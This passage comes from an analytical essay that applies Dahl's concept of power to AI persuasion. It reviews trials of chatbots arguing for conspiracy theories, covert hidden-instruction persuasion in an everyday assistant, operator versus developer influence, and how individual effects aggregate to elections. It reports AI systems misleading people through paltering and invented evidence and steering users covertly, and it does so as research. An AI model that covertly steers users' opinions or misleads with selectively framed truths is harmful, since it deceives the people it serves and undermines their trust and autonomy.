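| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |

Every participant had a persuasive conversation, so these results are changes from before the conversation to after it. Earlier studies with the same method had found almost no change in groups without a persuasive conversation. In the first two experiments, the AI moved people towards the theories about as far as it moved others away from them. Participants also rated the AI that argued for the theory as more informative and its arguments as stronger, so their own impressions would not have warned them.

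Large shifts against a theory were more common than large shifts towards it, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points in that direction, while 7 percent of those who heard the case in favour moved as far towards it. The difference was larger in what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, the proportion who would share a post supporting a theory fell by 24 percentage points after arguments against it, and rose by no more than 9 points after arguments in favour from any of the four models tested.

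Restricting the AI to accurate claims cut its ability to raise belief in conspiracy theories by about two thirds, while its ability to lower belief stayed roughly the same. One reason for the drop was that the AI did not argue for the theory as instructed in 15 percent of the conversations, and participants' belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. But even when the AI complied, it raised belief only 64 percent as much as the standard model did.

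The remaining effect came largely from true statements that the AI selected or presented without context so that they suggested a false conclusion. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. It fits the definition of manipulation even though each statement may be true.

After the experiments, a second AI conversation corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points among the people the AI had misled, leaving it 5.8 points below where it started. In the fourth, corrections left the effect of arguing against the theories intact. So two effects of similar size can differ in whether they last after people learn which claims were false. This difference is closer to the narrower view's concern, and a single measurement of M does not capture it. The comparison is imperfect because the correction was itself an argument against the theory, and would probably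 have lowered belief even among people the AI had not misled.

### Whose goal the AI pursues

Google DeepMind and Costello and colleagues both gave the AI its goal, as researchers do in most persuasion trials. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a hidden instruction told the model to argue against whatever position the participant held on universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone), so it promoted the policy to some people and criticised it to others. It would be odd to conclude that the model has power for or against basic income, because the researchers chose which side it argued.

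Dahl counted only people and their organisations as actors, so A in these trials is the researcher. Outside a trial, A is usually the operator, the company or campaign that deploys the model, and the AI's messages are A's means. But M doesn't depend on A's intent, so it can also measure influence that nobody planned, such as a slant in a model's ordinary answers.

The effect of a persuasive AI then has two parts. Suppose that 40 percent of people support a policy without any AI, 43 percent do after talking with a model that has no assigned goal, and 50 percent do after talking with the same model when an operator has told it to favour the policy:

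P(x | model told to favour x) − P(x | no AI) = 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10

The model's default effect is 0.43 − 0.40 = 0.03, and the operator's instruction adds 0.50 − 0.43 = 0.07. A trial that compares only the first and last groups measures the total, 0.10, and cannot separate the two effects. Measuring the developer's influence, a third quantity, requires comparing models with different training.

| Quantity | What researchers randomize | What stays the same |
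|---|---|---|
| What an operator can do with the model | The instructions, including a version with no goal | The model |
| What the model does uninstructed | Whether people use the model or a comparison condition | The absence of any assigned goal |
| What a developer can do through training | Which version of the model people use | The instructions |

### Separating the model from the operator

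In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) measured the first two quantities in one trial. They asked 616 people in the UK to rate feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Three groups then spoke aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes. In one group, the AI had no assigned position. In the other two, the researchers told it to maintain opposite positions, one in each group, but did not tell it to persuade anyone. The fourth group recorded a short statement of their own views without an AI.

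| Instruction to the AI | Shift compared with no AI | Model's default effect | Added by the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain that feminism has not gone far enough | −0.96 | −0.37 | −0.59 |
| No assigned position | −0.37 | −0.37 | 0 |
| Maintain that feminism has gone too far | +0.38 | −0.37 | +0.75 |

Frantzi and colleagues conclude that the AI was more persuasive when the assigned position matched its own leaning, which is true of its total effect. But once the default effect is subtracted, the instruction moved people about equally far in both directions, since the difference between 0.59 and 0.75 could easily be chance. The transcripts are better evidence that the model argued one side more readily. It engaged with the reasons of 83 percent of the people who disagreed when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, but only 25 percent when it argued the opposite.

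The default effect of −0.37 comes from one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired. Part of the effect may reflect ten minutes of further thought, since the comparison group recorded only a short statement.

A model can also have a default effect when it only reports facts. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) studied accounts of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and a 1968 student protest. The 1,912 participants read summaries by GPT-4o or from Wikipedia (*AI biases can influence people's perception of history*, 2026). Karell says the AI's accounts could influence opinions even when they were accurate and nobody had asked for persuasion, though the effects were modest (*AI's hidden bias*, AlphaGalileo).

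Many studies of uninstructed models measure only propensity. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), researchers asked a Google model to improve people's posts while preserving their meaning. Its edits made the posts more favourable towards every topic tested except atheism, but this result does not show how far readers' opinions would move.

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 everyday conversations with five models. All but three of the 7,657 replies they examined contained at least one persuasive technique. The most common, an appeal to logic, appeared in 69 percent of replies. A definition that includes nearly every reasoned answer is of little use for identifying manipulation, and the simulated users had no opinions to change.

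### The developer's part

Developers can change a model's tendency to persuade without meaning to. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, trained a small, freely available model on about 1,000 factual arguments about uncontroversial topics. Although nobody told it to persuade, the trained model argued for conspiracy theories in 59 percent of cases where simulated users expressed doubt about them, up from 23 percent before the training.

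Training can also change a model's effect on people, as the gap of about three points between two versions of GPT-4o in the British political experiments suggested. Costello and colleagues found a much larger difference in their fourth experiment, which randomly assigned participants to one of four models. All four had the same instructions, which allowed them to invent evidence. When told to argue for a conspiracy theory, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 lowered it by 14.0 points because it usually argued against the theory or refused to take part.

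These models differ in more than their safety training, so the 37-point gap between Claude and GPT-5.2 can't be attributed to any one decision by a developer. But most of the gap is probably due to Claude following the instruction in 97 percent of conversations and GPT-5.2 in only 21 percent. An operator's power therefore depends on which instructions the developer's model will follow.

This also means that nobody can divide an effect neatly between the operator and the developer. With a compliant model, the operator could have prevented the rise in belief by giving a different instruction, and the developer could have prevented it by training the model to refuse. Each can have an M equal to the whole effect, so their values need not add up to the total.

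Responsibility can overlap in the same way. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues for tracing responsibility through everyone who contributed to a model's judgment, including its developers, deployers and overseers. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) holds that people who give an AI a goal are more responsible when it pursues that goal in unexpected ways. Ordinary people's judgments are partly consistent with these views. In experiments described in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants still regarded developers as a cause of harm when the AI played the leading role. But these are claims about blame, and someone can have a large M without deserving blame.

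### When the system itself would hold the power

Lazar allows that something other than a person can have power. He suggests that A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under the effective control of another agent. A need not be conscious or morally responsible. A program that only applies fixed rules is a tool of the people who deploy it, but a system that learns its own behaviour, and works too fast and at too large a scale for anyone to control, may hold power itself. Lazar considers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear cases.

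The trials support his first condition much better than his third. In Frantzi and colleagues' experiment, a short instruction reversed the AI's influence, so whoever wrote the instructions controlled that influence. GPT-5.2's refusal to promote conspiracy theories shows some independence from the operator. But its developer may well have trained it to refuse, in which case the power to limit the operator belongs to the developer.

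A trial that attributes power to the system would first have to establish a default effect by leaving the goal open and randomly assigning people to use the system or a comparison condition. Researchers would then need to check that the effect keeps the same direction when users word their questions differently and operators write different neutral instructions. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) includes a simple version of this test. The paper asked a model 30 times to choose a random popular butterfly, and the model chose the monarch every time. It then asked which butterfly should go on a birthday invitation, to see whether the preference survived a change of context. A slant that disappears when someone rephrases the question is weak evidence that the direction belongs to the system.

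A stable slant could still be the developer's doing, so the trial would also have to test control. Researchers could randomly select some copies of the system and instruct them to stop favouring one side, and have the developer try to train the slant out of others. If either attempt worked, the operator or developer would at least be able to take control. To have control in practice, they would also need to notice the slant. A company with millions of users cannot read every transcript as a research team can, so the test should give operators only their normal monitoring tools and see whether they find the slant and stop it.

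Lazar's second condition, the ability to do otherwise, is harder to test. One sign would be that a system changes its approach when its first attempt fails but keeps pushing people towards the same result. None of the trials described here combines these tests. If one did, and it showed influence that the system's developer had neither chosen nor managed to remove, the case for calling that influence the system's own power would be much stronger.

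## Does an effect found in a study carry over to ordinary use?

Dahl specified a means and scope for every amount of power. He also held that the purpose of the research determines whether two cases of power are comparable.

In a typical persuasion trial, a chatbot argues about one policy for about ten minutes with someone who has agreed to listen. This design suits a researcher who wants to rank models by how well they argue. It is less suited to testing whether a company could shift its users' opinions through an everyday assistant, because most people open a chatbot to do things like plan a trip or fix a spreadsheet, and politics may never come up.

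### An assistant with a hidden instruction

Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested both means on the same group of people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own assistant, with web search, voice and image features like those of commercial chatbots. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 by default and offered Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. They emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For the first four weeks, they paid participants to use the assistant for tasks such as planning trips, so that people would know and trust it before the main experiment.

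In August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 active participants to three groups for eight weeks.

| Group | People | Assistant during the eight weeks | Chat in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | About autumn |
| Covert persuasion | 1,422 | Told to argue against the person's view on universal basic income | About autumn |
| One overt conversation | 632 | Unmodified | Argued against the person's view on universal basic income |

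The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and because it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money or automation. In the hidden instruction, they told the model to wait for a natural opening, explain the policy and add one or two sentences for or against it. The model could do this at most once per conversation, and could not mention basic income if no opening came. Participants received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

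In the final survey, everyone answered three questions about basic income just before and just after the chat. The answers from before the chat give the effect of the covert persuasion. The researchers combined the control and overt groups as the comparison condition because both had used the same assistant until then. The answers from after the chat give the effect of the overt conversation compared with the chat about autumn.

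| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift on a scale from 1 to 5 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift on a yes/no question, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals. In the last row, support for a payment of $1,500 a month counts as a vote for it, and any other answer counts as a vote against it. If x is voting the way the assistant argued, M is about 0.01 for the covert persuasion (indistinguishable from zero) and 0.21 for the overt conversation.

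Velez and colleagues call the covert effect of 0.034 statistically significant. They had planned a one-sided test because they expected movement only in the direction argued, and the effect passes that test, but the interval in the table just touches zero. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the covert persuasion worked at all. It is strong evidence that any effect was small, since even the top of the interval, 0.07, is only a fifth of the effect of one overt conversation. None of the weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected an effect.

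### How often the argument came up

The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations, and 60 percent of the group encountered at least one mention. These two figures are compatible because each person had many conversations, about 65 on average. If every conversation had had the same 3.4 percent chance of a mention, the share of people with at least one would have been

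1 − (1 − 0.034)⁶⁵ ≈ 0.89

or 89 percent. The actual share was much lower because the openings were concentrated among people who often discussed money or work. A count of political conversations can therefore give a poor idea of how many people had one.

Even 60 percent is probably a larger share than would encounter a mention on an ordinary platform. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered one. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested questions about economic topics on the home page. They estimate that reaching 60 percent without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

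AI would have had fewer chances to influence people on other subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8 percent of conversations on the platform, and everyday matters of money and work in 4.5 percent. The war in Iran came up in 0.7 percent, immigration in 0.3 percent and abortion in 0.04 percent.

### The effect on people who encountered the argument

The 0.034 is an intent-to-treat effect, so it includes people who never encountered the argument. Write c for the share of people who have a conversation in which the assistant argues against their view, and who have it only because of their assignment. If the hidden instruction changes nobody else's opinion, then

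intent-to-treat effect = c × (effect on those people) + (1 − c) × 0

and dividing by c gives

effect on those people = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.067

The 0.51 is the increase in the share of final survey respondents who had such a conversation. It is lower than the 60 percent who encountered a mention, partly because the assistant sometimes hedged instead of arguing its side. The result is the complier average causal effect, which Velez and colleagues report as 0.068 from unrounded figures, with a confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.136.

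The calculation assumes that nobody would encounter the argument only if the assistant lacked the instruction. This is safe here, because fewer than one percent of people in the other groups had a conversation in which the assistant argued its side. The calculation also assumes that the instruction influenced people only through such conversations. If hedged mentions also moved people toward that side, 0.067 is too high, but either way the figure is much smaller than 0.36.

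### Why rarity does not explain the whole gap

If the covert persuasion had failed only because it was rare, people who encountered it would have moved as far as people in the overt conversation, and the effect across the whole group would have been 0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18. The observed effect was less than a fifth of that.

Both models could clearly persuade people. In tests on Prolific before the main experiment, a single conversation arguing against the participant's view of basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. The wording of the hidden instruction also doesn't seem to be the main reason the covert effect on basic income was so small. During the four introductory weeks, the researchers gave half of the participants an assistant with a similar instruction, to present social media as good for mental health, and gave the other half a balanced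 assistant. They also paid people to discuss the subject. The one-sided assistant moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the covert effect for basic income.

A more likely reason is that the covert argument was very short. In a typical conversation where it appeared, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. In the British experiments on political persuasion, the number of claims a chatbot made was closely related to how much it changed people's views, and a chatbot can make only a few claims in 54 words.

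Timing also matters because the researchers measured the overt effect minutes after the conversation, whereas the covert argument could be days or weeks old by the final survey. In the British experiments, about 40 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If 40 percent of the expected 0.18 also remained, that would leave about 0.07, which is twice the observed effect instead of five times. This adjustment probably overstates the fading, since many participants first encountered the argument in the last three weeks. Velez and colleagues planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so they can't show how much of the overt effect would have lasted.

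Their data contain some signs of fading. Among people who had a conversation with an opening for basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099, or 0.14 for those who encountered the argument. With a seven-day window, the figures fell to 0.059 and 0.087. The researchers warn against treating these estimates as causal, because participants' use of the assistant determined who was in each subgroup.

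The researchers also report that more exposure did not produce more persuasion. They replayed each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings that person would provide. In the covert group, the third with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78, but the effect was no larger in the top third. This is weak evidence against a relationship, because the trial could easily miss a difference of the size to be expected. The group as a whole averaged 1.2 persuasive conversations and moved by 0.034, so if the effect rose in proportion to exposure, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 further than the bottom third.

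### What users noticed

A company could strengthen covert persuasion by having the assistant raise the topic more often or make longer arguments, but users might notice. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and the episode quickly became public.

Some participants in the field experiment apparently noticed even the restrained version. On 1-to-5 scales, the covert group agreed slightly more than the control group that the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points) and that it felt biased (0.12). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it (0.13) or keep using it (0.14). The overt chat gave a much stronger impression of trying to persuade, raising it by 1.55 standard deviations over the chat about autumn, compared with 0.13 for the covert assistant.

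Velez and colleagues conclude that manipulating users would hurt a company commercially, but their evidence is limited. The covert group trusted the assistant as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. Because the researchers paid people to use the assistant, the number of messages can't show whether users would have left. Only the small drop in stated willingness to continue suggests that they might. A company with a strong political aim might accept a loss of that size.

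### Receiving and accepting a message

The reasoning behind the complier effect applies to any form of influence that reaches only some people. If those who never encounter a message are unaffected by it, the average effect over everyone is

effect in use = chance of exposure × effect given exposure

Most persuasion trials make the chance of exposure almost 1 by paying people to have the conversation, so they measure only the second factor.

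*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from the political scientist John Zaller, who described persuasion as first receiving a message and then accepting it. The psychologist Carl Hovland addressed the same problem in 1959, when he tried to explain why a third to a half of the audience often changed their opinions in experiments, while a well-known study of an election campaign had found that only about 5 percent of voters did. He pointed out that experiments use a captive audience, ask about subjects that matter less to people, and measure opinions soon after the message. All three are also true of most trials of AI persuasion.

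The effect given exposure in the formula has to be the effect on the people who would actually encounter the message. Suppose a chatbot moves a typical trial participant by 10 points, and 5 percent of its users talk to it about politics. Multiplying the two gives an average effect of 0.5 points across all users. But if the users who raise politics are mostly committed partisans, and would move by only 2 points on average, the true figure is 0.1 points. Zaller's work suggests that this is a realistic worry, because the people who follow politics most closely receive the most messages but are also the hardest to persuade.

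Chen and colleagues tried to measure both steps. In a survey experiment with about 5,200 people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Support rose by about 13 percentage points immediately and was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case was equally persuasive. In a second experiment, on three policies, the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not clearly more persuasive than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

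The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk with a chatbot. Even with an offer of $1 for taking part, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement wrote at least two messages. Using the longer-lasting effect of 5 percentage points,

effect in use = (73 / 8,253) × 0.05 ≈ 0.0004

So M is about 0.05 for someone who has the conversation and about 0.0004 for someone who sees the invitation.

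Chen and colleagues also estimate that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements. This comparison depends heavily on how they discounted the survey results. They asked 12 experts how large the effect of unskippable YouTube advertisements would be in the real world, as a share of the effect in the survey. The median answer was 14 percent, and the range was 1 to 60 percent. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1 percent, for the advertisements and made no reduction at all for the chatbot. At their price of 5 cents per view, the median answer would make the advertisements much cheaper:

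$0.05 / (0.14 × 0.05) ≈ $7 per persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a cautious figure for the advertisements. They also acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, because their Prolific participants engaged with it more than the people recruited through Meta did. For comparison, the covert effect in the later field experiment was about 9 percent of the overt effect.

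### Differences between topics and countries

The effect on people who are exposed also varies. Opinions about basic income moved by 0.56 to 0.82 standard deviations in the Prolific test but by 0.36 among the voters in the field experiment. Nobody randomly assigned people to one study or the other, so the difference could come from the participants, the chats or both.

Results also vary in trials on other subjects. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the 2025 trials, notes that the chatbots in Lin and colleagues' election experiments improved opinions of a candidate only among people who had initially opposed the candidate. The chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed policies rather than the candidate's personality, and they had less effect in the United States than in Canada or Poland. The commentary's explanation is that opinions are harder to change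 when voters already know the candidates and take cues from their party. In Google DeepMind's manipulation trials, results also differed between countries and between subjects.

The direction of the argument can matter too. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven models on two issues. The models were considerably more persuasive when arguing for a policy than against it. They also outperformed standard campaign advertisements, which the older Claude models had only matched. Results from one generation of models may therefore not apply to the next.

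In the field experiment, whether the assistant argued for or against basic income affected exposure to the argument differently from acceptance of it. The assistant could slip in a case for basic income more easily than a case against it.

| | Argued for basic income | Argued against basic income |
|---|---|---|
| People who encountered a mention | 65% | 56% |
| Conversations with a mention, per person | 3.0 | 1.8 |
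| Covert effect on people who initially disagreed | 0.057 | 0.022 |
| Overt effect on people who initially disagreed | 0.22 | 0.42 |

Supporters of basic income moved further than opponents in the overt conversation but, if anything, less under covert persuasion. The second difference could easily be chance. Still, the table shows why a trial that guarantees exposure can be a poor guide to who would be influenced most in ordinary use.

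### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on a sample of 250,000 conversations with Claude in late September. In the United States, 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for.

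According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10 percent of US conversations on Election Day touched on politics and more than 5 percent concerned elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* also found that people sought information more than recommendations, and that they asked more such questions near elections.

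Claude's users are a small part of the public. In April 2026, about 4 percent of US adults surveyed by the research organisation Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos said they had used Claude in the past week. Users of other chatbots may behave differently. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, about 0.7 percent of conversations between August and late September concerned the midterms, close to Anthropic's September figure.

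An average over all elections also hides the elections where influence is most likely. Anthropic reports that people were much more likely to ask for help with a decision in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters often know little about these contests. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who were unsure of an answer accepted wrong advice about as readily as right advice. A chatbot could therefore have a larger M for a vote on a local judge than for a vote on a senator.

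### Doubts about transfer, and replies to them

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that chatbots persuade people in experiments but argues that getting their attention is harder, since people outside a study can ignore a chatbot or close the window. Tadepalli argues that the effects found in studies do not translate into real-world persuasion at all. He mentions a campaign in the 2026 midterms that used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7 percent of whom replied. Even if every reply had led to a conversation as effective as the overt one about basic income, M per voter contacted would have been only 0.017 × 0.21 ≈ 0.004.

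Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 percent of it on the Republican side, yet Democrats did about four points better in key races than polls had predicted. But seeing an advertisement made with AI is different from talking with an AI, and an election result has no comparison group, so the Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert foreign influence campaigns, in which none of the five reached a real audience of any size. Those campaigns used models from 2024 or earlier, and their main problem was again that few people saw their material.

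In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that experiments may instead understate what AI can do, partly because ethical rules restrict them. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts that posted text written by GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. The accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. In an earlier OpenAI test, paid raters had placed the same model's written arguments at about the 78th percentile.

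This is a useful counterexample because the people on the forum didn't know they were in a study. However, they had asked for counterarguments, so the accounts didn't have to win their attention. The result is also a percentile, which ranks the AI against other users but doesn't give a value of M. The accounts also used false identities, including that of a rape victim, so part of their success may have come from deception that an honest chatbot would not use. Linch still thinks that AI persuasion in general is below the level of a typical human professional, because its visible effects in the world seem so small.

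Velez and colleagues note that a determined company could make an assistant more persuasive than theirs by giving it a less restrained instruction, drawing on biased sources or training the model specifically to persuade. The formula gives a rough idea of what this might achieve. In the British experiments, selecting the most persuasive of several candidate replies raised the effect of a small model by about half. If training did the same for the covert argument, and every user encountered it, the effect would be 1.5 × 0.067 ≈ 0.10 standard deviations. That is three times the observed effect but less than a third of the effect of one overt conversation. However, basic income was a favourable topic, and the researchers expect smaller effects on a more polarized issue or in a prominent election.

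Growing use of chatbots for political questions could matter more than better covert persuasion, because it changes how a chatbot can influence people. In July 2026, the New York Times reported that voters were photographing their ballots and asking chatbots to help fill them in. These voters raise the subject themselves, pay attention to the answer, and may read a long one that covers every contest. Neither the covert nor the overt effect is a good estimate for this case. The covert effect of 0.034 comes from a sentence or two on a subject the user had not raised, and the overt effect of 0.36 comes from a chat that most people could tell was trying to persuade them. A trial for this case could recruit people who already intend to ask a chatbot about their ballot, and randomize which way its answer leans on a hypothetical ballot measure.

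## Can effects on individuals be added up into power over a population?

Suppose a randomized trial finds that using a chatbot raises the probability of voting for a ballot measure by 0.01 on average, and the chatbot has a million users. Multiplying the two gives 10,000 extra votes. This is a reasonable estimate of the net change if the trial's participants resemble the other users and nobody's conversation affects anyone else's vote. But it doesn't show how many people's votes the chatbot changed, or whether it changed the result of the election.

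### The number of people behind an average

Take a trial in which 50 percent of the treated group and 40 percent of the comparison group choose x. M is 0.10, but opposite movements may have cancelled out. Everyone belongs to one of four types:

| Type | Chooses x with the AI | Chooses x without it | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses x | Yes | Yes | a |
| Pushed towards x | Yes | No | t |
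| Pushed away from x | No | Yes | w |
| Never chooses x | No | No | n |

The trial gives two equations:

a + t = 0.50

a + w = 0.40

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives t = 0.10 + w. Since w cannot be negative, t is at least 0.10. Nor can a be negative, so by the first equation t is at most 0.50. The AI may therefore have pushed 10 percent of people towards x and nobody away, or 50 percent towards x and 40 percent away. In the second case, it changed what 90 percent of people did.

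*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves that limits of this kind are the tightest the data allow, however many people take part. In its example, half of the users shown the old version of a website click, and so do half of those shown the new version. The new version may have affected nobody, or it may have affected everybody by causing half of the users to click and stopping the other half from clicking.

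Further information or assumptions can narrow the range:

| What researchers add | Share pushed towards x | Share pushed away |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10–50% | 0–40% |
| Choices with and without the AI are not negatively correlated | 10–30% | 0–20% |
| Participants' earlier opinions, in the example below | 10–20% | 0–10% |
| The AI pushes nobody away | 10% | 0% |

The second row uses a method from *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024). If what people would do with the AI were unrelated to what they would do without it, the share pushed away would be 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. A positive correlation makes that share smaller. Wu and colleagues consider this a mild assumption in medicine, because a patient's health affects the outcome with or without treatment. Similarly, people's existing opinions probably affect their decisions with or without persuasion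 by the AI.

For the third row, suppose that half of the participants already leaned towards x. The AI raises the share choosing x from 75 to 85 percent in this group, and from 5 to 15 percent in the other. In the first group, 75 percent would have chosen x without the AI, so it could have pushed at most the remaining 25 percent towards x. In the second group, only 15 percent chose x with the AI, so it could have pushed at most 15 percent towards x. The groups are the same size, so the limit for all participants is the average, 20 percent.

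The last assumption is the strongest. Researchers can refute it by finding a group in a trial that moved the other way, but they can't confirm it from the two overall shares. Studies of political messages often rely on it when they report a persuasion rate, which is the share of people persuaded among those who would not have done x anyway. In this example the rate is 0.10 / 0.60, or 17 percent, but without the assumption it could be as high as 0.50 / 0.60, or 83 percent. The rate also depends on how many people received the message. In *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of blame in political rhetoric, the same effect on donations implies a rate of 0.94 percent if the message could reach everyone and about 9.45 percent if it could reach a tenth of them.

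Repeated randomization can help estimate effects on individuals when the decisions are quick. Powermeter rearranged the results of each search separately, so with enough searches researchers could estimate an effect for each user. This doesn't work for opinions, because the first conversation may change the answer a person gives after the second.

### Ten students and the New Haven police

Even if we knew exactly whom an AI influenced and by how much, that would not give us a single amount of power. Dahl illustrates the problem by comparing his own power with that of the New Haven Police Department. He can make each of ten students come to an examination on a Friday afternoon, with a probability close to 1, when they would rather leave town. The police can stop about half of the students who park near his office from staying past the time limit. Dahl does not say who has more power, because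 he sees "no valid way of combining the three variables" of scope, number of people and change in probability.

Dahl allows two actors to be ranked when two of the three are the same. For example, if both seek the same response from the same number of comparable people, the one with the larger M has more power. But the researcher has to decide who is comparable, and he notes that persuading 49 undergraduates to support federal aid to education is not equivalent to persuading 49 senators.

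Multiplying M by the number of people gives a net count of changed votes, but whether that count measures the kind of power someone cares about is a separate judgment. Suppose one assistant shifts a million voters by 0.01 each, and another shifts 20,000 voters by 0.50 each. Both change a net 10,000 votes, so they are equally powerful if only the total matters. But the first has almost no power over any one voter, while the second determines the vote of about half the people it reaches. If those 20,000 people all live in one district, the second may also decide a local contest that the first barely affects.

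### Power over a collective decision

A group's decision can have its own M. Dahl supposes there is a 0.6 probability that at least two thirds of Democratic senators will support the President's education proposals, and that this rises to 0.8 if Lyndon Johnson, the majority leader, works for the proposals. Johnson's M is the difference, 0.2. Dahl could do nothing to change the probability, so his own M is zero.

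The same calculation works for a ballot measure. The margin is the percentage voting yes minus the percentage voting no. Forecasters expect a margin of −2 points, and their uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. The measure passes if the margin is above zero, which is two thirds of a standard deviation above the forecast, so its chance of passing is about 25 percent.

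Suppose an AI raises support by 1 point. Each voter who switches from no to yes changes the margin by two votes, so the expected margin rises by 2 points, to zero, and the chance of passing rises to 50 percent. M is 0.01 for an average voter but 0.25 for the result. The table applies the same shift to other forecasts.

| Expected margin without the AI | Chance of passing without it | Chance of passing with it | M for the result |
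|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% | 0.000007 |
| −6 | 2% | 9% | 0.07 |
| −2 | 25% | 50% | 0.25 |
| +4 | 91% | 98% | 0.07 |

The AI has the same effect on voters in every row, so its power over the result depends partly on how evenly everyone else is divided. It also depends on how uncertain the forecast is. With a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 3, M falls from 0.25 to 0.08 in the −2 contest and rises to 0.03 in the −15 contest.

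### When people affect each other

The 1-point shift is correct only if the effect on individuals stays the same across a whole population. Interference, in which one person's treatment affects another person's outcome, can make the effect on a population larger or smaller. Suppose that a chatbot coaches a few job applicants in a trial and raises their chance of an offer from 10 to 20 percent. If all 100 applicants for ten jobs then use it, ten people still get jobs, so the average effect is zero.

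Political messages can have the opposite problem, since people who receive one may pass it on. In *Mass Political Information on Social Media*, Enríquez, Larreguy and colleagues measured this with Facebook advertisements before Mexico's 2018 municipal elections. A non-partisan organisation paid for 26-second videos about irregularities that federal auditors had found in each municipality's spending. The experiment did not involve AI, but its design would suit a trial of AI persuasion.

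The researchers first randomly assigned 128 municipalities to have none, 20 percent or 80 percent of their electorate targeted with advertisements. They then divided each municipality into groups of neighbouring precincts and randomly chose which groups to target to reach the assigned share. This let them compare three kinds of neighbourhood: targeted ones, untargeted ones in the same municipalities, and ones in municipalities with no advertisements.

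The effects were clearest in municipalities where the auditors had found few or no irregularities, about half of the total. The table shows how much the governing party's vote share increased there, compared with municipalities that had no advertisements.

| Share of the electorate targeted | Effect in targeted neighbourhoods | Effect in untargeted neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2–3 points | Negligible |
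| 80% | 7–8 points | Almost as large |

An ordinary trial inside one of the 80 percent municipalities would have found almost no difference between targeted and untargeted neighbourhoods, although both had moved by about 7 points.

Extrapolating from the smaller campaign would also have underestimated the effect of the larger one. A rise of 2.5 points among a fifth of voters is 0.5 points across the municipality. Targeting four times as many people should then raise the total by about 2 points, less than a third of the actual rise.

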